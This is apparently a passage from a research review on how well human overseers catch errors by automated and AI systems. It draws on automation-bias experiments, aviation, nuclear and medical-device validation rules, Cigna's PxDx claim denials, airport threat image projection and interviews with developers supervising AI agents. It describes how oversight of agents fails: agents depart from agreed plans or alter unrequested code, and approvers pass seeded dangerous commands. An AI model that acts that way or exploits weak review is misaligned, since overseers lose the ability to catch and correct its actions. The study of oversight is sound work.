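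In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Advice from the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

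A developer could test whether a recruiter notices discriminatory patterns in a month of results, or give the job of finding them to someone with access to all the decisions.

### Where people did catch errors

The strength of automation bias varies between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The four without it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three others with suitable experts found only weak evidence. One explanation is that crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly and have no reason to check.

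The mammography experiment is a strong counterexample because radiologists followed wrong suggestions even on a familiar task. But their choices affected no patients, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people check more carefully when the outcome matters to them.

*Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised field experiment, run over several years, in which an algorithm helped child protection workers decide which real reports to investigate. The algorithm reduced the workers' tendency to investigate Black children, particularly those with low risk scores. The workers prevented some investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm would otherwise have caused. Many staff in the service have little experience, and turnover is high.

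The workers and the algorithm seem to have complemented each other because they tended to make different mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, people caught almost none of the commands that the automated check had missed. Before adding a human check, a developer should therefore find out whether people catch the errors the software misses. The child protection study measured patterns of investigation rather than how often workers caught planted errors, so it gives no detection rate to compare with the others.

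People also do well when a fault is easy to see. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty code when the automatic checks failed, and nine of 12 found the silent defect in the refund task. Only one of 12 found a defect in a scheduling task, where the code merged two classes if one began just as the other ended.

### What planted errors measure

The experiments that count errors differ in how often the errors occurred and what people could use to find them:

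| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Evidence to check | Result when the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | The command | 13.6% refused |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two silent defects in six tasks | Requirements, code and tests | 39% fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three displays | Two answers in three | Screenshots and a record of steps | 39–65% judged correctly |
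| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 suggestions in 40 | The mammogram | 20–46% rated correctly |

Rarity can't be the only reason people miss errors, because the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of cases after the first ten. The table also doesn't show that commands are harder to check than mammograms, because the researchers chose which errors to plant, and that choice can determine the result. Dissanayake and colleagues would have reported a detection rate of 75% if they had used only the refund task, and 8% if they had used only the scheduling task.

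A seeded error therefore measures whether particular people catch a particular kind of fault under the conditions of the test. It can't represent a fault that nobody thought to plant. It also doesn't measure how often people reject sound outputs, and signal detection theory needs that rate as well as the rate at which people catch faults. Gosciak and colleagues could measure both because their caseworkers saw correct and incorrect suggestions. Their control group also showed how people would have done without advice. Without such a group, a researcher can't tell whether the AI misled somebody or the question was too hard.

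Testing whether an AI tool improves people's work requires a control group, even when users rate the tool highly. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in historical cases. But in a randomised trial, officials who used it worked no better or faster than colleagues without it. Adopting the system would have seemed justified to an agency that relied only on the ratings and the historical comparison.

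### What holds across tasks

The most consistent finding is that expertise in the work somewhat protects people from being misled by AI errors. Studies of programmers, radiologists and pathologists found this, as did two further medical experiments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all readers of X-ray images and by 9.6 points among students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested the diagnosis of ear infections and used an index on which values above 1 meant that the AI was misleading people. The index fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. If a developer tests a role with senior staff and then fills it with juniors, the detection rate will probably be lower than in the test.

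High confidence after a mistake also appears among programmers reviewing code and people checking web research. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were confident when working with it relied on it more. The same confidence rating can therefore reflect trust in one's own judgement or trust in the AI.

Warnings have protected people less consistently. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of cells by colour with help from a simulated system that was always wrong about one type of image. Participants who had been warned misclassified 32% of those images, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned and 4% for those who worked without the system. A second phase tested whether people had learned to make the system's mistake, and the error rates were 15% with the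 warning and 24% without. The warning seems to have limited what people learned from the faulty system, but it did little to stop them following its advice at the time.

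## Full rehearsals required before approval in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Most of the experiments described so far isolate one part of an oversight role, such as reading a command or taking back control of a car. Regulators of airliners, nuclear plants and medical devices expect companies to rehearse the whole job before approval, with realistic equipment and the kind of people who will do it. An airline pilot in cruise, like the engineer with her agents, spends much of the time watching automation and has to step in when it fails.

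### How many pilots an airliner needs

The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1523 requires the minimum crew of a large aircraft to be sufficient for safe operation. The assessment must consider each crew member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kinds of flying the aircraft is approved for, such as night or instrument flight.

Appendix D of the same regulations sets out what counts as workload. It lists six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It adds ten factors that affect how hard these functions are:

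- **Equipment:** how easy the controls are to reach and use, and how clearly warnings stand out and point to the right remedy.
- **Routine and emergency work:** the number, urgency and complexity of procedures, the amount of monitoring, the load from communication and navigation, and how much concentrated effort the crew needs and for how long.
- **Complications:** duties that take someone away from their seat, how far automation can contain a fault by itself, the chance that one emergency leads to another, and a pilot becoming incapacitated.

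A crew has to manage all of this at the same time. A comparable test for the engineer would include her permission prompts, the live log and her colleagues' messages in the same session.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one way to show compliance in its advisory circular *AC 25.1523-1* (1993). The manufacturer starts with analysis, including the task timelines that compare time required with time available, and then runs simulator and flight tests. The circular says that no absolute standard exists for interpreting the timelines, and uses them to find demanding moments for later tests and to compare the design with aircraft in service.

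Comparison with a proven aircraft is also the most common basis for accepting a new design. Pilots fly similar scenarios in both cockpits, or compare the new one with their experience of the old, and give coarse rankings of workload. Observers record errors, missed messages and trouble with checklists. A higher workload doesn't automatically rule out the new aircraft. For the aircraft to pass, the certification team must reach a consensus that properly trained pilots can handle everything in Appendix D.

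The flights should resemble real service. Crews work a representative schedule, including the longest permitted duty and the shortest permitted rest, and fly in bad weather and busy airspace. They take off with some equipment out of order, as airlines are allowed to do, and then deal with a further failure.

When the rules require at least two pilots, the tests must also show that if one is incapacitated at any point in the flight, the rest of the crew can land safely. The FAA supports this requirement with accident records from January 1980 to July 1989. In US airline service, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally each time. In private and other non-airline flying, 262 cases of incapacitation led to 180 deaths, and the FAA attributed all the deaths to having only one pilot. This is strong evidence that a second pilot helps, although the two kinds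 of flying also differ in other ways.

The FAA warns that comparison with an older aircraft is less informative when a design greatly changes the automation or the pilots' duties. Realistic simulation or flight tests may then be necessary. The same will often be true of AI oversight roles, because the work changes along with the automation.

### Choosing representative pilots

A manufacturer's test pilots know the aircraft far better than the airline pilots who will fly it. The FAA's circular therefore recommends including "line pilots", who routinely fly similar aircraft. After the investigations into the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published more detailed advice in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (December 2025).

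For certification tests, GAMA ranks operational pilots first and development test pilots last. It excludes development test pilots who helped design the aircraft or write the test scenarios. It recommends three to five crews, with more than three where a design is especially new or complex. Some pilots should have close to the minimum hours needed to fly the aircraft, and others more than 3,000. In a two-pilot test, both pilots should come from the same airline, so that differences in company procedures don't affect the results.

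Other characteristics matter only for some tests. A test of whether pilots understand a label should include pilots with different languages and cultures, while a test of whether they can reach a switch should include short and tall pilots.

Participants also need enough training that nobody can blame a poor result on unfamiliar equipment. But if the training focuses on one alarm, pilots may guess which failure is coming. The regulator normally has to approve the pilots, and should agree on the training with the manufacturer.

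These are voluntary recommendations from the industry that has to pass the tests, and they allow for cost and confidentiality. A manufacturer may use its own staff if it can't get enough airline pilots. Even so, GAMA's order of preference would rule out the common shortcut of testing an oversight role on the people who built it.

### One pilot alone in cruise

Large airliners in Europe need two pilots, and long flights carry extra ones so crew members can rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps, which they call extended minimum-crew operations. They argue that cockpit automation is already advanced enough for this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether it could be at least as safe as keeping two pilots on duty.

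*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on nine crews who flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In each crew, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. That pilot could call the captain back, but the captain was not allowed to act or help with decisions for 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking.

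In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. Four of the lone pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited for the fourth, when a diversion was unavoidable. Three of those five chose an airport before the captain returned. One of the three picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and discovered the mistake only when he reviewed the decision with the captain.

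In the second scenario, one hydraulic system overheated and another failed as the captain sat down. The pilots used a 0-to-10 version of NASA-TLX to rate how mentally demanding their time alone was. The median was 7.9, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario, but two pilots gave the maximum and two gave zero.

All nine pilots carried out the checklist for the failures correctly. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. Three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which ruled out every nearby airport and pointed them to London, about an hour further away. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether the crews did this deliberately, to gain a safety margin, or by mistake.

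Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs by entering data, calculating landing distances or joining in decisions. Several pilots called the rule artificial. The captains had not slept, so they had less reason to hold back than someone who felt groggy. But the rule required the person responsible for the flight to stay inactive in an emergency, and a role that depends on such a rule is unlikely to work as designed.

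The simulator may also have made it easier to call for help. Pilots said they might hesitate on a real flight to wake a captain for a problem that could resolve itself, especially if the interruption upset the schedule. The engineer might likewise hesitate to wake a colleague at night.

By GAMA's later standards, the sample was large but unrepresentative. Only three crews came from a single airline, and every pilot who flew alone had at least 3,200 flight hours. Less experienced pilots might have called the captain sooner or made different mistakes.

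### Sleep, fatigue and incapacitation

In a second experiment, one pilot in each crew actually slept. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, had hoped for ten crews but recruited five in ten months. The pilots arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours' sleep. Two crews completed a planned rest period of two and a half hours. The other three crews' rest was cut short after 67 minutes, and they faced a simulated engine fire about four minutes after the resting pilot woke.

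| Average time from the start of the engine fire | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the engine's fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Released first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Released second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Cleared the fire warning | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions. The large gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, which isn't urgent. But one of the three pilots who were woken early judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs. A developer who looked only at the times for the urgent actions would have missed this.

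Fischer and colleagues note that sleep inertia usually affects accuracy more than speed, so the experiment relied on a relatively insensitive measure. The pilots whose sleep they could record had also woken from light sleep after about 38 minutes. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be harder.

Four of the five pilots who stayed awake reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start and a ban on coffee may have made them more tired than usual. One pilot suggested that in an emergency the person at the controls could be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken.

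A lone pilot may also collapse or become confused. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons et al., 2024) cites a 1971 simulation in which colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. The report found no single device that detects all forms of incapacitation. A sensitive monitor raises many false alarms, while a less sensitive one may respond only after the pilot has been asleep for several minutes. Inactivity is also an unreliable sign, because a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long stretches of cruise.

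Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the crew would find out seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague in the next seat took to notice in the simulation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Roelen and colleagues also analysed survey responses from 6,300 European pilots. Of the 4,161 who gave usable descriptions of incapacitation or impairment they had experienced or seen, 39% mentioned fatigue, often because they or a colleague had fallen asleep. Pilots with such experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the survey can't establish how often this happens. Still, the responses suggest that a test in which every lone pilot stays alert would leave out an ordinary risk.

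### Why the role did not pass

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined these results with reviews of earlier research and examined events that might occur in cruise, from a radio call to a fuel leak. It concluded in June 2025 that equivalent safety could not currently be demonstrated. The main obstacles were fatigue, sleep inertia, physical needs, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and the difficulty of detecting incapacitation.

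Some of these obstacles could be identified without a simulator. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between toilet breaks, but the lone pilot would have to stay seated for up to two and a half hours. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can still act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time, even though sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

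The manufacturers can reasonably reply that the research started from today's cockpits, while the concept depends on new equipment to support the lone pilot. Some of that equipment already exists, including autopilots that descend automatically when cabin pressure falls. Pilots in the A350 experiment also said the aircraft's automation made the double hydraulic failure manageable, and several said the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus. But Zon and Roelen could not estimate how well the planned support systems would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details.

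Another argument is that pilots already fly alone while a colleague takes a short rest. Zon and Roelen accept that some situations would be similar. But European guidance limits such a rest to 45 minutes, less than a third of the period tested in the simulators.

A more serious weakness is that neither simulator experiment included crews who flew the same scenarios with both pilots on duty throughout, so the researchers couldn't measure how much worse the lone pilots did, if at all. A two-pilot crew might also have picked the closed airport. The project found that nobody had shown the new role to be as safe as the old one, but it didn't show that the new role is more dangerous. Either finding would be enough for a regulator that requires proof of equivalent safety to keep the second pilot.

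EASA plans to develop and evaluate new cockpit technology in flights that still have two pilots, and would reconsider the idea only if the technology proves its benefit there. A company that wants to replace a second reviewer with an automated check could likewise run the check alongside both reviewers first, and remove one only after seeing which errors the check catches and misses.

### Validating a nuclear control room

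The NRC has a more formal procedure. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) explains how its staff review the design of a control room. One of the last steps is integrated system validation, in which crews operate the complete control room in a realistic simulator. After earlier checks have established that the displays and controls provide what each task needs, the validation tests whether people, equipment and procedures work together.

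The applicant first chooses a range of scenarios, including normal operation, equipment failures, accidents, tasks that operators find difficult, and periods of high or changing workload. NUREG-0711 warns against favouring scenarios that are easy to stage, familiar from textbooks or likely to go well. In the Halden simulator study, half the crews failed the complex version of the burst-tube accident, but a validation that used only the simple version would have shown complete success.

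The participants should be people who will work in such a control room, not trainers or engineers. NUREG-0711 also excludes members of the design organisation and people who took part in earlier evaluations, and it tells applicants not to select crews for being especially good. Crews should train until their performance is stable, so that the test doesn't measure how quickly they learn.

The applicant then measures how the plant behaved, how well the crew did its tasks, what the crew understood, how heavy the workload was, and whether the equipment suited people physically. The plant's condition alone can be misleading, because a reactor may stay safe after a wrong action that would have been serious a few minutes later. Similarly, if the engineer approves a destructive command, her oversight has failed even if the database survives because the server is offline.

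Before the test, the applicant sets a criterion for each measure. The criterion may come from an engineering requirement, such as starting a pump before the water falls to a certain level, or from the performance of an existing system, an accepted norm or expert judgement. The applicant also states which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. If crews don't meet the criterion for a deciding measure, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the control room counts as validated.

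Generalising from the test is harder, because often only a few crews take part. If one crew in five would mishandle a certain accident, there is still a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five randomly chosen crews would all handle it correctly. Running the same five crews through ten scenarios gives 50 results, but still covers only five crews' habits and abilities. Under NUREG-0711, applicants should give the statistical and logical basis for their conclusions and allow a margin because performance will vary more in real operation than in the test. A crew that meets a ten-minute limit with two seconds to spare is therefore weak evidence that crews would meet it in real operation.

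### Fifteen users and a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices such as infusion pumps, whose users range from specialist nurses to patients at home. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) focuses the final usability test on critical tasks. These are tasks that could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if users do them wrongly or not at all. Setting the dose on an infusion pump would normally be critical, while adjusting its screen brightness probably wouldn't.

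The manufacturer tests the finished design, or an equivalent, with representative users under realistic conditions. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. Testers watch without helping. Afterwards they ask participants about every error, near miss and difficulty to find its cause.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If nurses and patients would use a pump differently, that means at least 30 people in total. The guidance cites an experiment by Laura Faulkner (2003), who had 60 people use a web-based timesheet and then drew random groups from them. Groups of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average, and none found less than 90%.

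Finding most of the problems in a timesheet is different from estimating how often people will make a dangerous mistake. If users or crews behave independently and each has the same chance *p* of making an error, the chance of seeing that error at least once among *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 5 crews | Chance of seeing it with 15 users |
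|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% |

A test with 15 people will probably expose a common error and miss a rare one. If none of the 15 makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer would need to test about 300 users and see no errors.

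The FDA partly avoids this problem by not setting a required success rate. The manufacturer must instead analyse the cause of each serious error, even if only one participant made it, and consider whether a design change would prevent it. It must then retest any parts it changes. This works well for faults such as a confusing button, which one person's mistake can reveal, but less well for lapses of attention, because an interview can't show how often a tired nurse will overlook a clear warning.

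### Proof, participants and passing

In all three industries the company that wants approval has to produce the evidence, and the regulator can reject it.

| | Airliner crew | Nuclear control room | Medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Preferably airline pilots | Plant operators | Each group of intended users |
| Usual number | 3 to 5 crews | No fixed number, often a few crews | At least 15 per group |
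| What counts as passing | Certification team agrees that trained pilots can do all the work | Crews meet criteria set in advance, or the applicant resolves the failures | Manufacturer explains serious errors and reduces the remaining risk as far as practicable |

The burden of proof decided the outcome of the European project. The simulator tests involved too few crews to settle whether one pilot is as safe as two, and that uncertainty counted against the change. If pilots' unions had instead had to prove that the new role was dangerous, the change would probably have gone ahead on the same evidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also places duties on providers, but a provider may never have to produce this kind of evidence.

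The three ways of judging a rehearsal also have different weaknesses. A certification team can consider factors that scores miss, but its members may all overlook the same problem. The nuclear criteria are harder to loosen after the test, though they are useful only if they were well chosen. The FDA's analysis of individual errors helps designers most but doesn't establish how often people will fail. An AI developer would do best to start with the nuclear approach and add the FDA's interviews to find out why overseers missed an error.

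### What AI oversight lacks

An aircraft manufacturer can compare a new cockpit with one that airlines have flown safely for years, but no such reference exists for a person who supervises six AI agents. The developer could compare the role with an existing one, such as approving a single agent's commands. However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so matching their performance would prove very little. A better comparison might be with engineers who do the same work without AI, writing their own commands and reviewing one another's, although somebody would first have to measure how often they make serious mistakes.

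The product also changes faster than the tests allow for. When a cockpit gains one new system, the FAA accepts an evaluation limited to that change, and the FDA can ask for new tests of a single screen. These limited tests work because the rest of the product stays the same. But an update to an AI model can change the commands an agent chooses, the explanations it gives and the mistakes it makes across every task at once. Even if the engineer's screen looks the same, the developer can't assume that last month's result still applies.

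Aviation and nuclear power can also rely on licences. Pilots and reactor operators in certification tests have met the same minimum standard as those who will later do the job. People who oversee AI agents may be senior engineers or new recruits, and no common examination establishes what they know. A result from one company's staff may therefore be a poor guide to how another's would perform.

Finally, engineers know many of the ways a pump, engine or hydraulic system can fail and can build scenarios from them, but an AI agent accepts open-ended instructions and can fail in ways nobody has listed.

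## What records, interviews and accident investigations show about roles in use

A rehearsal can include only the failures somebody thought of, and it ends after a few hours or days. Once people hold an oversight role, their employer can see how they work in the sixth month, at the real error rate, with real deadlines and managers. But unlike the developer of a test with seeded errors, the employer usually doesn't know the correct answer in each case, so an error the overseer misses may never be discovered.

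### Decision times, override rates and queues

Review software often records when a case opened, when the person decided and what she chose. From these records an employer can calculate the time per decision, the length of the queue and the override rate, meaning the share of the system's outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. The override rate depends on the system as well as the person:

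override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose two companies each have 10,000 decisions on record:

| | Faulty outputs | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected | Override rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive overseer | 50 | 45 | 55 | 1% | 5 |
| Poor system, inattentive overseer | 500 | 50 | 50 | 1% | 450 |

Both managers see the same 1% override rate. The high approval rate among Claude Code users is ambiguous for the same reason. The trend doesn't help much either, because the override rate falls both when the system improves and when the overseer stops reading.

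To tell the two companies apart, someone has to recheck a random sample of the outputs that the overseers approved. Among 500 approvals, an expert with enough time would find about 23 missed errors at the second company and most likely none at the first. Rechecking the overrides instead would find none of the missed errors, though employers may be tempted to do it because overrides produce the complaints.

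Decision times are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If a proper review takes the engineer 45 seconds and she typically answers in four, she is not reading the commands. But a 45-second response doesn't prove that she read the command, because she may have been doing something else. Averages can also hide skipped reviews. She could approve nine prompts in five seconds each, leave the tenth open for almost seven minutes, and still average 45 seconds. An employer should therefore look at the share of decisions that were made in less time than it takes to read the case.

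An empty queue is also ambiguous, but queue length, time per prompt and refusals are more informative together. If the engineer's time per prompt drops from 40 seconds to 12 whenever more than ten prompts are waiting, and she refuses fewer commands then, she is probably clearing the queue by reading less.

### 1.2 seconds per denied claim

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, who signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor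 said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a later lawsuit set out their positions. But the average can be roughly checked against the number of claims one medical director reportedly denied in the first two months of 2022, which was 121,000. A doctor who spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each. Even if the true average was several times 1.2 seconds, it would still be unclear what the doctor was reviewing. The count comes from an internal spreadsheet, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about it.

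Whether ten seconds is enough depends on the job. Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in Becker's, the company also says that a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time. In the court filing, Cigna says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. A doctor can't decide in a few seconds whether a particular patient needed a test. That may be long enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but the software has already found the mismatch, so she adds very little.

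Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that a doctor had ordered for a man with bone pain. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors using PxDx never saw patient records.

A single reversal doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and neither do appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica reported a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which use a different process that requires approval before treatment. Patients in those plans appeal about one in five denials, and about 80% of those denials are overturned. If patients appealed 5% of PxDx denials and 80% of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would reverse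 4% of its PxDx denials. That could look like 96% accuracy, although nobody would have re-examined the 95% that patients didn't appeal.

Patients sued in 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide, because doctors used the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the insurance plans, which would let an algorithm decide as long as a doctor "pushes the button". It also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

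No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent or whether it was enough. The court had to take the patients' account as true because, as Courthouse News explains, a judge at this stage asks only whether a claim is plausible. It dismissed one of their three legal claims outright, and found that PxDx had never processed the insurance claims of three of the six patients. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

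Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Using a record this way can change the work it measures, because overseers learn that speed matters to their managers.

### Fictional weapons in X-ray images

Airports can supply the correct answers that ordinary records lack. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener marks the bag as suspicious, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. If she lets it through, the software records a miss and notifies her. The test runs during normal work, with a real queue of passengers, and can continue for years.

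Threat image projection results accumulate slowly for any one screener. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, found that the data can measure an individual reliably only if the airport combines enough images over time. A screener who catches 16 of 20 fictional threats has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is 56% to 94%. She may also have received harder images than her colleagues, such as a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag.

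Pooling the data across many screeners makes it possible to study the role itself. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed records from an international airport and found that detection suffered when screeners worked at a high rate for more than about ten minutes. An employer can use a result like this to set session length.

However, screeners can adapt to the test. If the library is small, they start to recognise the pictures. They may also notice an unnatural edge or an object in an impossible position. Their score then rises while their ability to find an unfamiliar weapon stays the same. Frequent fictional threats also keep screeners expecting to find something, which may counteract the low-prevalence effect. The resulting measurements won't apply to a checkpoint that switches the software off.

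The software tests only whether the screener notices a threat in an image, not whether she searches the bag, finds the weapon or stops the passenger. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover US government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so a checkpoint could fail them even if its screeners did well on projected images.

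An employer could insert harmless copies of dangerous commands into the engineer's queue in the same way. It would have to keep writing new ones and make sure none of them runs if she approves it.

### What developers check and what they skip

Interviews can show how overseers go about their work, which decision times and planted threats do not. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, almost all of whom used AI agents several times a week.

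The developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the task into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. Most never looked at its reasoning, and those who did mostly glanced at it. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

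The developers mainly checked the agent's work by reviewing the finished code, and how closely they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer read every line of software that other teams relied on, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Developers also had to restart their review after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else too.

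Under these conditions the developers took four shortcuts. The last column of the table gives a fault that each one could miss.

| Shortcut | Reason for it | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan instead of its work | Following each step is too slow | The agent departed from the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | Test results are quicker to read than code | A requirement that no test covers |
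| Skim summaries and the outlines of functions | There is too much material to read | A small error inside a sensible-looking function |
| Trust the agent with unfamiliar tools | The developer can't judge the details | A mistake that only an expert would spot |

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That is a fair explanation, but it doesn't make the shortcuts safe. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the defects that had passed the automatic checks.

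The last shortcut is the hardest to detect from records, because in a log it can look like a long and thorough review. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

Interviews can't establish how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most were at well-resourced technology companies. They delegated fairly small tasks, which made it easier not to watch the agent as it worked, so the findings may not hold for agents that work for hours. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the developers' admissions that they skipped checks are more believable. Those admissions also show which habits a realistic test has to allow.

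### Whether overseers lose their skills

One developer reported having only a superficial understanding of the code because the agent had written it. Developers who work this way for years may become worse at judging code in general, and a test before deployment would not reveal that decline.

Aviation has studied this problem for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in reading the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. AI overseers depend more on these mental skills than on manual ones.

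Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

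The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The drop was also very fast for a loss of skill, given that each doctor had done thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, which would be easier to reverse.

The evidence over longer periods is mostly descriptive. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software to handle clients' fixed-asset records. When the firm stopped using it, the staff discovered they could no longer do the work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the decline, because the software had kept producing acceptable results.

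These studies give good reason to expect some loss, but none provides a rate that a developer could apply to people who oversee AI agents. An employer can measure the loss directly by having overseers do a few cases unaided every few months and comparing the results with their earlier ones.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

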